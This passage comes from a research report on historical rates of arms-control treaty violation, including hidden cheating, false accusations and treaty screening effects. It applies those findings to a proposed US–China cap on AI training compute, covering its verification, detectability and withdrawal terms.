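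The Iran deal is the clearest example of exit without prior cheating. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left in 2018, arguing that the limits were too weak and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its part in regional conflicts. According to Wasil and colleagues, IAEA reports showed that Iran at first continued to comply. It began to exceed the limits as American sanctions tightened. A count of secret cheating would leave out the American withdrawal that led to this.

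States can also sign an agreement and never become bound by it. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) uses the Uppsala data to study the gap between signing a treaty and ratifying it, the step that makes it binding. In its data, 33 states had signed but not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales. One of them, the United States, announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

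The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between the size of this gap and the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. This is some evidence that inspections do not deter governments from joining, but it covers only agreements that governments were willing to sign. A state that strongly objected to inspections might have stayed out or had them removed during negotiations. The researchers suspect that domestic politics explains most of the gap. In the United States, for example, ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. They base this suspicion on individual cases and earlier research, since their own data do not measure domestic politics.

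Exit is sometimes less damaging. North Korea is the only state that has left the NPT in more than fifty years, and the treaty still binds its roughly 190 other members. The United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty in 2002, the year the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect. But a treaty between two rivals ends when either one leaves. The compute cap might have half a dozen parties, but if the United States or China left, the other would have little reason to stay.

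## Why the recorded rate can differ from the true one

The rates compared so far leave out undetected cheating, and some count unverified accusations as cheating. They also cover only states that chose to join, many of them because they did not want the banned weapon anyway.

### Cheating that nobody has found

The true rate is the recorded rate divided by q, the share of defections that have become known. Kaplow's nine nuclear defectors are 4.7% of the NPT's roughly 190 parties, which here include the five nuclear powers.

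| Share known (q) | Implied defectors | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 36 | 18.9% |

Nobody can measure q directly, because that would require counting cases nobody knows about. But indirect evidence makes some values more plausible than others.

If only half of the NPT members that ran bomb programmes had been found out (q = 0.5), nine more would have run programmes that are still unknown today. The rough list of 41 capable members includes the nine known defectors and 32 others, among them Australia, Belgium, Canada and Finland. If all the hidden programmes were in those 32 states, 18 of the 41 capable members, or 44%, would have defected. It is hard to believe that nine more of these governments kept such a secret through decades of elections, leaks and opened archives. For programmes that began before about 1990, a q of 0.8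 or 0.9 seems more reasonable.

The record is less complete for recent programmes. Among the best-known nuclear cases, the median lag between a programme's start and its exposure was 11 years. If half of the programmes still hidden came to light every 11 years, we would now know about 92% of those that began 40 years ago, 72% of those that began 20 years ago and only 27% of those that began five years ago. These figures are optimistic, because the 11-year median leaves out programmes that nobody has exposed. A clean record over the past decade is therefore weak evidence that nobody cheated.

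Whether a violation is discovered also depends partly on luck. Iraq may have been less than a year from its first nuclear test when the Gulf War exposed its programme, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. The war was fought over Kuwait, and without it, a test might have been the first clear sign of the programme. A state that tests a bomb usually reveals its programme, so the programmes most likely to stay hidden are those that a government abandoned early.

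When a new government opens its predecessor's files, they can show whether inspectors missed any cheating. This happened in two states that had declared chemical weapons, Syria and Libya. Inspectors already knew that Syria's declaration was false, but they had visited Libya for seven years without finding its hidden shells. Detecting one case out of two would suggest a q of 0.5, though two cases are far too few to rely on.

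The value of q also depends on when it is measured. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites historical research which found that Japan systematically broke the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s and that the United States failed to detect most of the violations. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20% heavier than announced. Historians now know about these violations, so they no longer distort a count of past cheating. But a government deciding whether to trust a rival needs to know how much cheating is discovered in time to respond, and in Japan's case that was less than half.

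The right q probably also varies between treaties. The recorded rate for biological weapons, 1.6%, is about a third of the nuclear rate. If 90% of nuclear defections have become known but only 30% of biological ones, the true rates are almost the same, at 5.3% and 5.4%. The lack of biological weapons inspectors could therefore explain the whole difference between the two recorded rates, although nothing proves that it does.

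### Iraq in 2003

Recorded rates can also be too high, because some accusations are false. In 2002 and early 2003 the U.S. government said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the evidence was a purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for uranium centrifuges. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no evidence of active programmes. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003, and its search teams found some chemical shells from before 1991 but no revived nuclear programme. They concluded that the tubes were for ordinary rockets.

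The error stemmed from Iraq's real cheating. Western intelligence had underestimated the nuclear programme before 1991, and Iraq had lied to inspectors for years afterwards, so analysts tended to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of more deception. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping full records, so it could not prove that they were gone.

This false alarm doesn't change the number of NPT defectors, because Iraq was already one of them. But it would have wrongly added about twelve years to a measure of time spent in breach.

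Both errors fit into one formula. If a share f of the recorded defections is false, and a share q of the real ones is recorded, the true rate is the recorded rate × (1 − f) ÷ q. If one of the nine nuclear cases were false and q were 0.9, the true number would be 8 ÷ 0.9, or about nine, so the two errors would nearly cancel out. If no cases are false, the strict list of five defectors with a q of 0.5 gives ten, and so does the full list of nine with a q of 0.9. The choice of list can therefore matter as much as the estimate of hidden cheating.

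### Disputes over the American compliance report

Many of the accusations in the five records come from the U.S. State Department's annual compliance report, which critics have attacked from both sides. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity" with very few firm conclusions. It was about a third as long as the 2005 edition. In it, the State Department said it was unclear whether Russia was meeting its obligations on biological weapons, and left out both suspected small nuclear tests by Russia and China and Russian press reports of a missile, the R-500, that might break the INF Treaty. Spring and Dodge blamed a lack of satellites and other intelligence resources, and a long-standing official habit of tolerating violations.

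The 2020 edition drew the opposite complaint. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, analysts who favour arms control argued that the Trump administration was using the document to justify leaving treaties. The State Department now asserted that Russia had carried out experiments that released nuclear energy, but did not know "how many, if any" had taken place in 2019. It could not rule out similar experiments by China. The supporting details were classified. The department also criticised Russia for breaking promises from 1991 and 1992 about short-range nuclear weapons, but did not mention that a planned American missile would break the corresponding American promise.

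Both sets of critics were partly right. Spring and Dodge were right to distrust official silence about the INF Treaty, even though the missile they named was not the 9M729. They were less careful in saying that Syria had "enormous stockpiles of biological weapons", as no inspectors have reported finding any. The Federation of American Scientists accepted that Russia had probably violated the INF Treaty and objected mainly to the American decision to leave it. The two statements about Russian tests are compatible, since a government may know about earlier tests without knowing what happened in 2019.

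A count of the findings in these reports would show Russia's and China's conduct on nuclear testing getting worse between 2012 and 2020, even if neither country had changed its behavior. American officials have since alleged that China carried out a secret nuclear explosion in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. Such a test would not count as a violation by a party, because the 1996 test ban treaty has never entered into force. But President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis", so even a false accusation can weaken a restraint.

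People who distrust official accusations can also be wrong. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) said that all of Washington's annual charges of Soviet violations were open to dispute, except the one about the Krasnoyarsk radar. But the United States had been accusing Moscow of keeping biological weapons since 1984, and Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 that the charge was true.

### Good behaviour or easy promises?

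Chayes and Chayes, two American lawyers who had served in government, argue that states generally keep their agreements. They treat this as a working assumption because they think nobody can measure compliance overall. For example, they ask how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Those who assume that states usually comply with treaties give three reasons. Officials have little time to reassess the pros and cons of every rule, so following the treaty is easiest. Governments spend years negotiating treaties that suit their interests. They also draft treaties with great care, which would be pointless if nobody felt bound by them.

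When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame ambiguous wording, an inability to comply, or the years some obligations take to carry out, rather than a decision to cheat. For example, four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported how much they used. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise. Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty can survive some misconduct, much as the police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the speed limit.

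Downs and his colleagues accept that compliance is high but dispute what it proves. They argue that governments may have a good record because they rarely sign agreements that would be hard to keep. In their analogy, a school board member who supports cuts to music funding is delighted that her district's orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a rival district without cuts, but she hasn't considered that hers may have switched to easier music. Downs and his colleagues measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

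Their model explains why the depth of a treaty should matter. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to uphold a cut of 5%. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so even permanent retaliation cannot uphold a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the example shows how a state that keeps a modest promise might break an ambitious one.

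Several arms treaties fit this argument. The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70% by 1985. The INF Treaty and START are harder to explain, because they required deep cuts and the parties made them. Downs and his colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so Moscow might have made many of the cuts anyway. That is possible, but this kind of reply makes the theory hard to refute, because any treaty that states have kept can be called shallow afterward.

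Their article's best example of enforcement involves oil tankers. Until 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges were at least three times the legal limit. New rules then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day, and almost all owners complied. The penalty clearly mattered, but a missing tank is also much easier to spot than oil discharged at sea, so the case doesn't separate the effect of punishment from the effect of detection.

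The five records support each side for a different kind of violation. Missing safeguards agreements and late declarations are common, and many result from incapacity or neglect. Secret weapons programmes are much rarer, and ambiguity or incapacity rarely explains them. Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign policy and found only forty notable cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. They infer that deliberate violations are rare, but the finding could equally mean that commitments are rarely inconvenient.

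The same treaty can also require much more change from one party than from another. The United States had already renounced biological weapons, so the treaty banning them required little change from it. The treaty required a great deal of change from the Soviet Union, which is the only one of the two known to have cheated.

### Screening and constraint

A treaty can constrain its members by changing what they do, or screen them by mainly attracting states that would have behaved the same way without it. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) compares the problem of telling these effects apart to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. The patients who take it differ from the others from the start, so simply comparing the two groups' health reveals little about whether the drug works.

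Von Stein tested the idea on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not. Much of this difference arose before countries made the promise. In the four years or so before acceptance, the share of these countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The Fund usually urged countries to accept the article only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

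Some influences on both signing and compliance are hard to observe, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. To account for them, Von Stein estimated three equations together, one for which countries sign, one for how signatories behave and one for how non-signatories behave, and allowed the unobserved influences in them to be correlated. After this adjustment, the legal promise itself seemed to do little to constrain governments.

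Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen for states that are likely to comply and constrain the states that join. A government may sign in good faith and later be tempted to break its promise in a crisis, when the likely damage to its reputation gives it a reason to keep it. Some countries may also have lifted their restrictions early because they planned to sign, so part of the improvement before signing may have been an effect of the treaty.

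Simmons and Hopkins also make a serious statistical criticism. Simmons had earlier estimated that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, while von Stein's comparable figure was 13. Simmons and Hopkins show that most of this gap came from modelling choices other than the correction for selection. With those choices held constant, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from 16.4 to 12.9 points. They also found that one variable von Stein used to predict signing could equal 1 only for countries that had already signed, which makes the model's estimates unreliable. Simmons was defending her own work, but these objections do not depend on that. Overall, there is good evidence of screening, and the constraint is real but uncertain in size, though cheating in this field threatens nobody's survival.

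### Did the NPT stop anyone?

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to separate the two effects for nuclear weapons. They used each country's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the NPT, matched similar country-years of members and non-members, and compared how often the two groups sought a bomb. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The chance was therefore about 83% lower for members. The 1.14% is not comparable with the 0.16% of party-years in which a defection began, because it comes from a matched sample rather than the whole membership.

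Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that. Some NPT members never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure and then found cheating too risky, and in some countries a later government may have regretted joining. All of them would claim they never wanted the weapons. The ideal test would assign membership at random or rerun history without the treaty, and neither is possible. The CSIS article therefore suggests that the NPT's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", meaning that no available data could settle it.

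Some of the NPT's apparent effect may be due to American pressure, if the matching doesn't fully account for it. Chayes and Chayes credit that pressure with stopping South Korea and Taiwan from building plants to extract plutonium in the 1970s. Both countries depended on the United States for their security, which gave them a reason to join the treaty as well as to give up their programmes.

Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden influence would have to be quite strong to reverse their result, but a weaker one could still make the true effect much smaller than 83%. They also reviewed thirteen statistical studies of the NPT. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Those seven are weaker evidence against the treaty than they may seem, because so few countries have sought a bomb that a study could easily miss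 a real effect. With so few cases, changing the dates of one or two programmes can also alter a study's result. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's work the most credible statistical answer so far. It is reasonable to conclude that the NPT held some states back, though nobody knows how many.

### What changes for a demanding agreement

The recorded rate is too low because some cheating stays hidden. An estimate for a demanding agreement, one whose members have to give up something they want, should therefore be higher than the recorded rate. The compute cap would probably be such an agreement. The adjustment should be small if the estimate is based on old nuclear programmes, and larger if it is based on biological weapons or recent conduct.

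False accusations make the recorded rate too high. They matter most for figures that include unproven American suspicions, such as the 3.2% for biological weapons, and hardly at all for violations that the state admitted. The direction of the bias in American reports has varied with the policy of the administration in office.

Correcting for selection raises the estimate, probably by more than correcting for the other two distortions changes it. Counting only capable states removes part of the problem, but the count still includes states that didn't want to build the weapon. Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose a reluctant state had joined the NPT instead of staying out. If constraint explained the whole difference between members and non-members, the state's yearly chance of pursuing a bomb would have fallen from 6.65% to 1.14%. If screening explained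 it all, the chance would have stayed at 6.65%. An even split gives 3.9%, more than three times the rate for existing members.

States that expect to cheat might also refuse to join a demanding agreement, which would keep the defection rate low without removing the danger. Downs and his colleagues suggest limiting membership to states that will seldom need to defect, but this would not help if the excluded states could build the dangerous system themselves. The NPT's history is somewhat more encouraging. In *Membership*, Kaplow (2022) finds that states were more likely to join when verification and enforcement looked strong, because they wanted assurance that others would comply. Strict inspections may therefore attract states that want a limit but do not trust their rivals, and those states have less reason to cheat.

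## How an AI agreement would differ from the historical cases

The historical rates, even after correction for hidden cheating and selection, come from agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An AI agreement would limit a technology that changes faster and is mostly owned by private companies. Some of the differences make cheating more likely than in the past, while others make it less likely or easier to catch.

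### What researchers propose and what governments discuss

The detailed drafts of an AI agreement come from researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, until someone knows how to do it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms.

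The agreement proposed by Scher and his co-authors sets a strict limit on the computing power used to train a model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount. Other drafts set the limit as high as 10²⁷ operations, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals. Scher and his co-authors accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering the American lead and exposing some secrets to inspectors, and that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal between Washington and Beijing that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

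The two governments are discussing much less than this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that their May 2026 summit in Beijing produced a dialogue on AI safety, which only Beijing announced as a formal outcome. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, American officials also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

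In Shenzhen, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US treasury secretary said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Nothing the presidents have announced limits which AI models anyone may train. They plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

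### A bigger prize for cheating

A nuclear bomb mainly protects its owner from attack. Some people expect the first country with superintelligence to be able to dominate all the others, and a government that believes this has a much stronger incentive to break the compute cap than any government had to break the NPT. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that even a lead of a few months could be an important advantage, especially if AI progress speeds up. Taken alone, this stronger incentive is a reason to expect more defection than in the past.

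*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence are in fact reasons not to race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, a rival that saw an American project nearing completion might attack its data centres. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. Even if the country kept control, the people in charge of the system would have more power than a democracy could check.

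A government that accepts all this would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected its rival to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, the main reason to cheat is the fear that the other side is already cheating, and reliable verification can remove that fear.

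The argument holds only if governments expect a sudden leap in military power that would defeat even nuclear deterrence, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. They must also think that winning the race would probably go badly. Suppose a government values shared restraint at 0, a safe victory at +1, and a war or loss of control at −10. A secret project that is certain to finish first is then worth starting if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the government values disaster at −5 instead, the threshold rises to about 17%. Scher and his colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, so two well-informed governments could reach opposite conclusions. Katzke and Futerman argue only that anyone who uses their assumptions to justify a race should prefer restraint, not that the assumptions are true.

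If AI does not give a decisive advantage, states would gain less by cheating, and the historical rates would be a better guide. A lead in AI may also be hard to keep. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, describes Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime atomic bomb project, and that rivals in AI would probably stay close behind the leader too.

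What a country could gain from AI also affects whether it would join an agreement. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a country which expects its lead to be decisive has little reason to accept monitoring, though the country behind it may welcome some. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, similarly objects to the AI Futures Project's plan on the grounds that Washington would not accept letting China catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. A country that signed under those conditions would have a lasting grievance as well as a motive to cheat.

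### What rivals could see

Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories because they need a lot of electricity and their cooling equipment is visible from above. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes with the amount of training each site could do in 90 days if its chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider sees | Operations in 90 days |
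|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Over 100 MW | A very large industrial site | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 3 × 10²³ |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. They rely on a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all four below that size. This is a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

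A lower cap would prevent more of the dangerous training, but it would also be much easier to break in secret. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100-equivalents, which would be very hard to hide. Breaking the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and his colleagues propose would take about 320, which would fit in a few shipping containers.

A government trying to hide a site could do better than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think monitors could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Such a site could avoid the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors of that scale. A project could also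 split its training among many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) warns that success with this technique is making undeclared clusters harder to find.

Sales records offer another way to look for hidden chips. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of the rest and leave about a million unexplained. Those unexplained chips would set a rough but high upper limit on the size of a secret project.

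The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise its plan, report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1% would be equivalent to about 200,000 of the 20.2 million chips. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project both escapes detection and advances fast enough to win at less than 10% in its scenario, and concludes that cheating would not be worth trying. One reader replied that China might gain even if its project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed the United States. The *AI 2040* team also regards the estimate as uncertain. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, its members had differing intuitions about covert projects and want more work on the question.

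These estimates concern whether monitors would find a project. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how long monitors would take to find it, which matters just as much.

Software is much harder to observe than hardware. A better training algorithm can fit in a few files, and research on it needs far fewer chips than a full training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways of checking limits on research, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring declared organisations. Even with these methods, legal and illegal research can look alike, as with biological weapons. Visibility is therefore a reason to expect states to defect less often from a high cap on training than from the NPT, but more often from a low cap or a ban on research than from the NPT.

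### Inspectors and secrets

Inspections that show a state is complying with an agreement can also reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a later war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this tradeoff to explain why arms control is rare, and Daley applies their argument to AI. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no level of inspection suits both.

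Daley's historical example is the 1963 negotiation over nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which needed inspections most.

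Daley imagines a modest AI agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size but remain free to carry it out. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories. The records could also reveal how a company trains its models. Hiding more of the detail would protect those secrets but leave more doubt about compliance. Daley argues that an improvement in one respect can make another problem worse. Better AI tools for analysing the records, for example, would catch more violations but also extract more secrets from the same data. Opponents of the agreement in each country could then use any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

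Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and have little connection to the rest of the economy. That separation is doubtful for the compute cap, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and inspectors would have to tell which was happening.

Engineers may be able to reduce this conflict. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip that can provide verifiable evidence of how the chip has been used. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply one of a pair of these processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of new devices. If they sampled one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance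 of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored devices (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and a 95% chance of catching a batch of 3,000. But governments would have to separately register or store the millions of existing chips that lack the extra processor.

Chinese and Western researchers are working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) compares methods based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and concludes that they vary in maturity and need more testing. If governments sign an agreement before these methods are ready, they may leave out inspections, as the negotiators of the biological weapons ban did, which would make cheating more likely.

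### Less time to catch a cheat

Other governments took years to discover Iraq's nuclear programme, but Iraq needed even longer to build a bomb. Under the compute cap, a government with a hidden stock of chips and a building to put them in could finish a training run in 90 days. If it had to build the data centre first, it would need about seven months in total, assuming it matched the fastest construction on record, which took about four months.

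If secret projects came to light at the rate the nuclear cases suggest, with half discovered within 11 years, other parties would have only a 4% chance of discovering a secret AI project within seven months. If half were discovered within a year and a half, about as long as American intelligence took to discover the Krasnoyarsk radar, the chance would be 24%. Monitors designed for AI might be faster, but they would have to be much faster to make discovery within seven months more likely than not.

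One illegal training run might not be enough to gain a lasting advantage. Scher and his colleagues say it is unclear how far today's best models are from superintelligence. If a violator needed several rounds of training over several years, other parties would have more chances to notice. The danger is greatest if AI systems can take over AI research, because the violator could then use its first illegal model to improve the next one. Baker and his co-authors note that a violator might use a model only inside one organisation, such as for AI research, which would delay its wider effects on society. Outsiders would then have fewer signs that it existed.

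Being able to cheat quickly makes a government more likely to cheat and makes each violation more harmful. Many arms agreements rely on the threat of retaliation, which does little to deter a country that expects to be beyond retaliation by the time its rivals find out.

### A cap that weakens with age

A fixed cap on training compute, such as 10²⁵ operations, allows more dangerous models each year even if every party complies, because researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing. A ton of mustard gas, by contrast, is as deadly in a treaty's tenth year as in its first if it is stored well.

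The size of the effect depends on how fast algorithms improve. If, for illustration, the computing power needed to train a given model halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need only 10,000 in a little over three years, the size at which satellites begin to miss data centres. Scher and Thiergart also cite an improvement in chips' performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. With both trends, the project's power use would fall from 130 megawatts to 10 in just over two years, but only with new chips, which are the easiest for monitors to track.

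Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the threshold falls. They are less worried about tracking new chips, because only a few companies can make them. The parties could regularly lower a cap to account for better algorithms, but that would require repeated negotiations and bring more companies and countries under its rules. Scher and his colleagues would instead restrict research on algorithms, which would slow their improvement but require checking what researchers do, a harder problem.

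Drift may reduce the number of recorded violations. A government that can make progress lawfully has less reason to cheat, just as the naval powers could compete in heavy cruisers once they had limited their battleships. The danger would still grow, but a count of violations would not show it.

### Companies as well as governments

Governments owned most of the weapons in the historical cases. Under the compute cap, governments would have to control private companies, which own most of the data centres and employ most of the researchers. In the AI Futures Project's plan, each country regulates its own companies and the others check the results.

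Inspections under the chemical weapons treaty show that inspectors can work in private factories, and the export control cases show how often companies break rules that their own governments want to enforce. If ten companies each had a 1% chance of breaking the cap in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10%. A company's breach is a defection by the state only if the government ordered it or knowingly let it happen. But governments could use this distinction as an excuse, as Pakistan did when it said A. Q. Khan had acted alone.

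Private ownership also makes it harder for a state to hide a violation, because a company's employees change jobs, its suppliers keep records and its competitors would gladly report a violation. Several of the proposals protect whistleblowers, which helps most in countries where employees can safely speak. Where they cannot, even a large programme can stay hidden, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did despite its huge staff. Overall, private firms raise the expected number of violations but probably do not make governments more likely to cheat deliberately.

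### Leaving on four months' notice

A party that can leave an agreement easily has less need to cheat, but others can rely on its promise less. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how this would apply to a compute cap binding China and NATO members. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveys sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once its goal is met. Several let a single country withdraw, as the NPT and the ABM Treaty do in response to extraordinary events.

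Finke recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawal, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leading members and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so Finke argues that the notice period should be no longer. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. The ABM Treaty required six months and the 1922 naval treaty two years.

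A short notice period has a drawback between the United States and China. If one gave notice after secretly preparing to train a larger model, the other would have only four months to respond. Finke's argument also depends on construction times and on how well members can see what outsiders are doing. With reliable monitoring of every country's chips, members would have earlier warning and could accept a longer notice period.

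An easy exit should lower the rate of secret cheating somewhat, since Finke expects violations to be more likely when an agreement leaves governments too little freedom. But by American accounts, Russia cheated on the INF Treaty even though the treaty had an exit clause.

In Finke's scenario, members have no shared off-switch for one another's chips, so a great power's main reason to comply is its reputation. Reputation matters most to a government that expects to need trading partners and allies, and Finke is unsure whether a country with very advanced AI would need them. This is another way AI could weaken a restraint that helped earlier treaties.

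### The case against nuclear comparisons

Some critics think that comparing AI with nuclear weapons does more harm than good. Hatz lists their main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private companies lead its development. Experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and nobody knows how fast it will advance. Because of these differences, a policy that worked for uranium may fail for software.

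Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. Nuclear history gives researchers terms for describing a rivalry, examples of ambitious proposals that governments once took seriously, and warnings. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. One of the studies Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected this plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A difference between AI and nuclear weapons can also be informative if it explains why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

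This is a good defence of learning from history, but a weaker defence of using historical rates. A warning can be useful even if the two technologies have little in common, whereas a rate of defection carries over only if governments face roughly similar temptations and chances of being caught. Daley makes a similar distinction, using arms control for its methods of thinking about verification without assuming that the strategic situation is the same. The Cold War treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that neither could win, and governments may not believe that about AI. Still, without this imperfect reference class, any estimate would be a guess with no record behind it.

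### Matching the records to the proposals

"An AI agreement" could mean several quite different promises, and each has a different closest relative.

| Type of AI agreement | Closest historical case | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cap on training by the United States and China | START and New START | Two rivals, large and visible objects | Those limits left a large margin for small violations |
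| Low cap, with every AI chip registered | Chemical Weapons Convention | Members declare old stocks and may keep some back | Chips have many lawful uses |
| Ban on dangerous AI research | Biological Weapons Convention | Purpose is hard to judge from outside | AI research can spread as files |
| Ban that exempts the leading AI powers | NPT | A few states keep what the rest give up | Companies could supply AI across borders |
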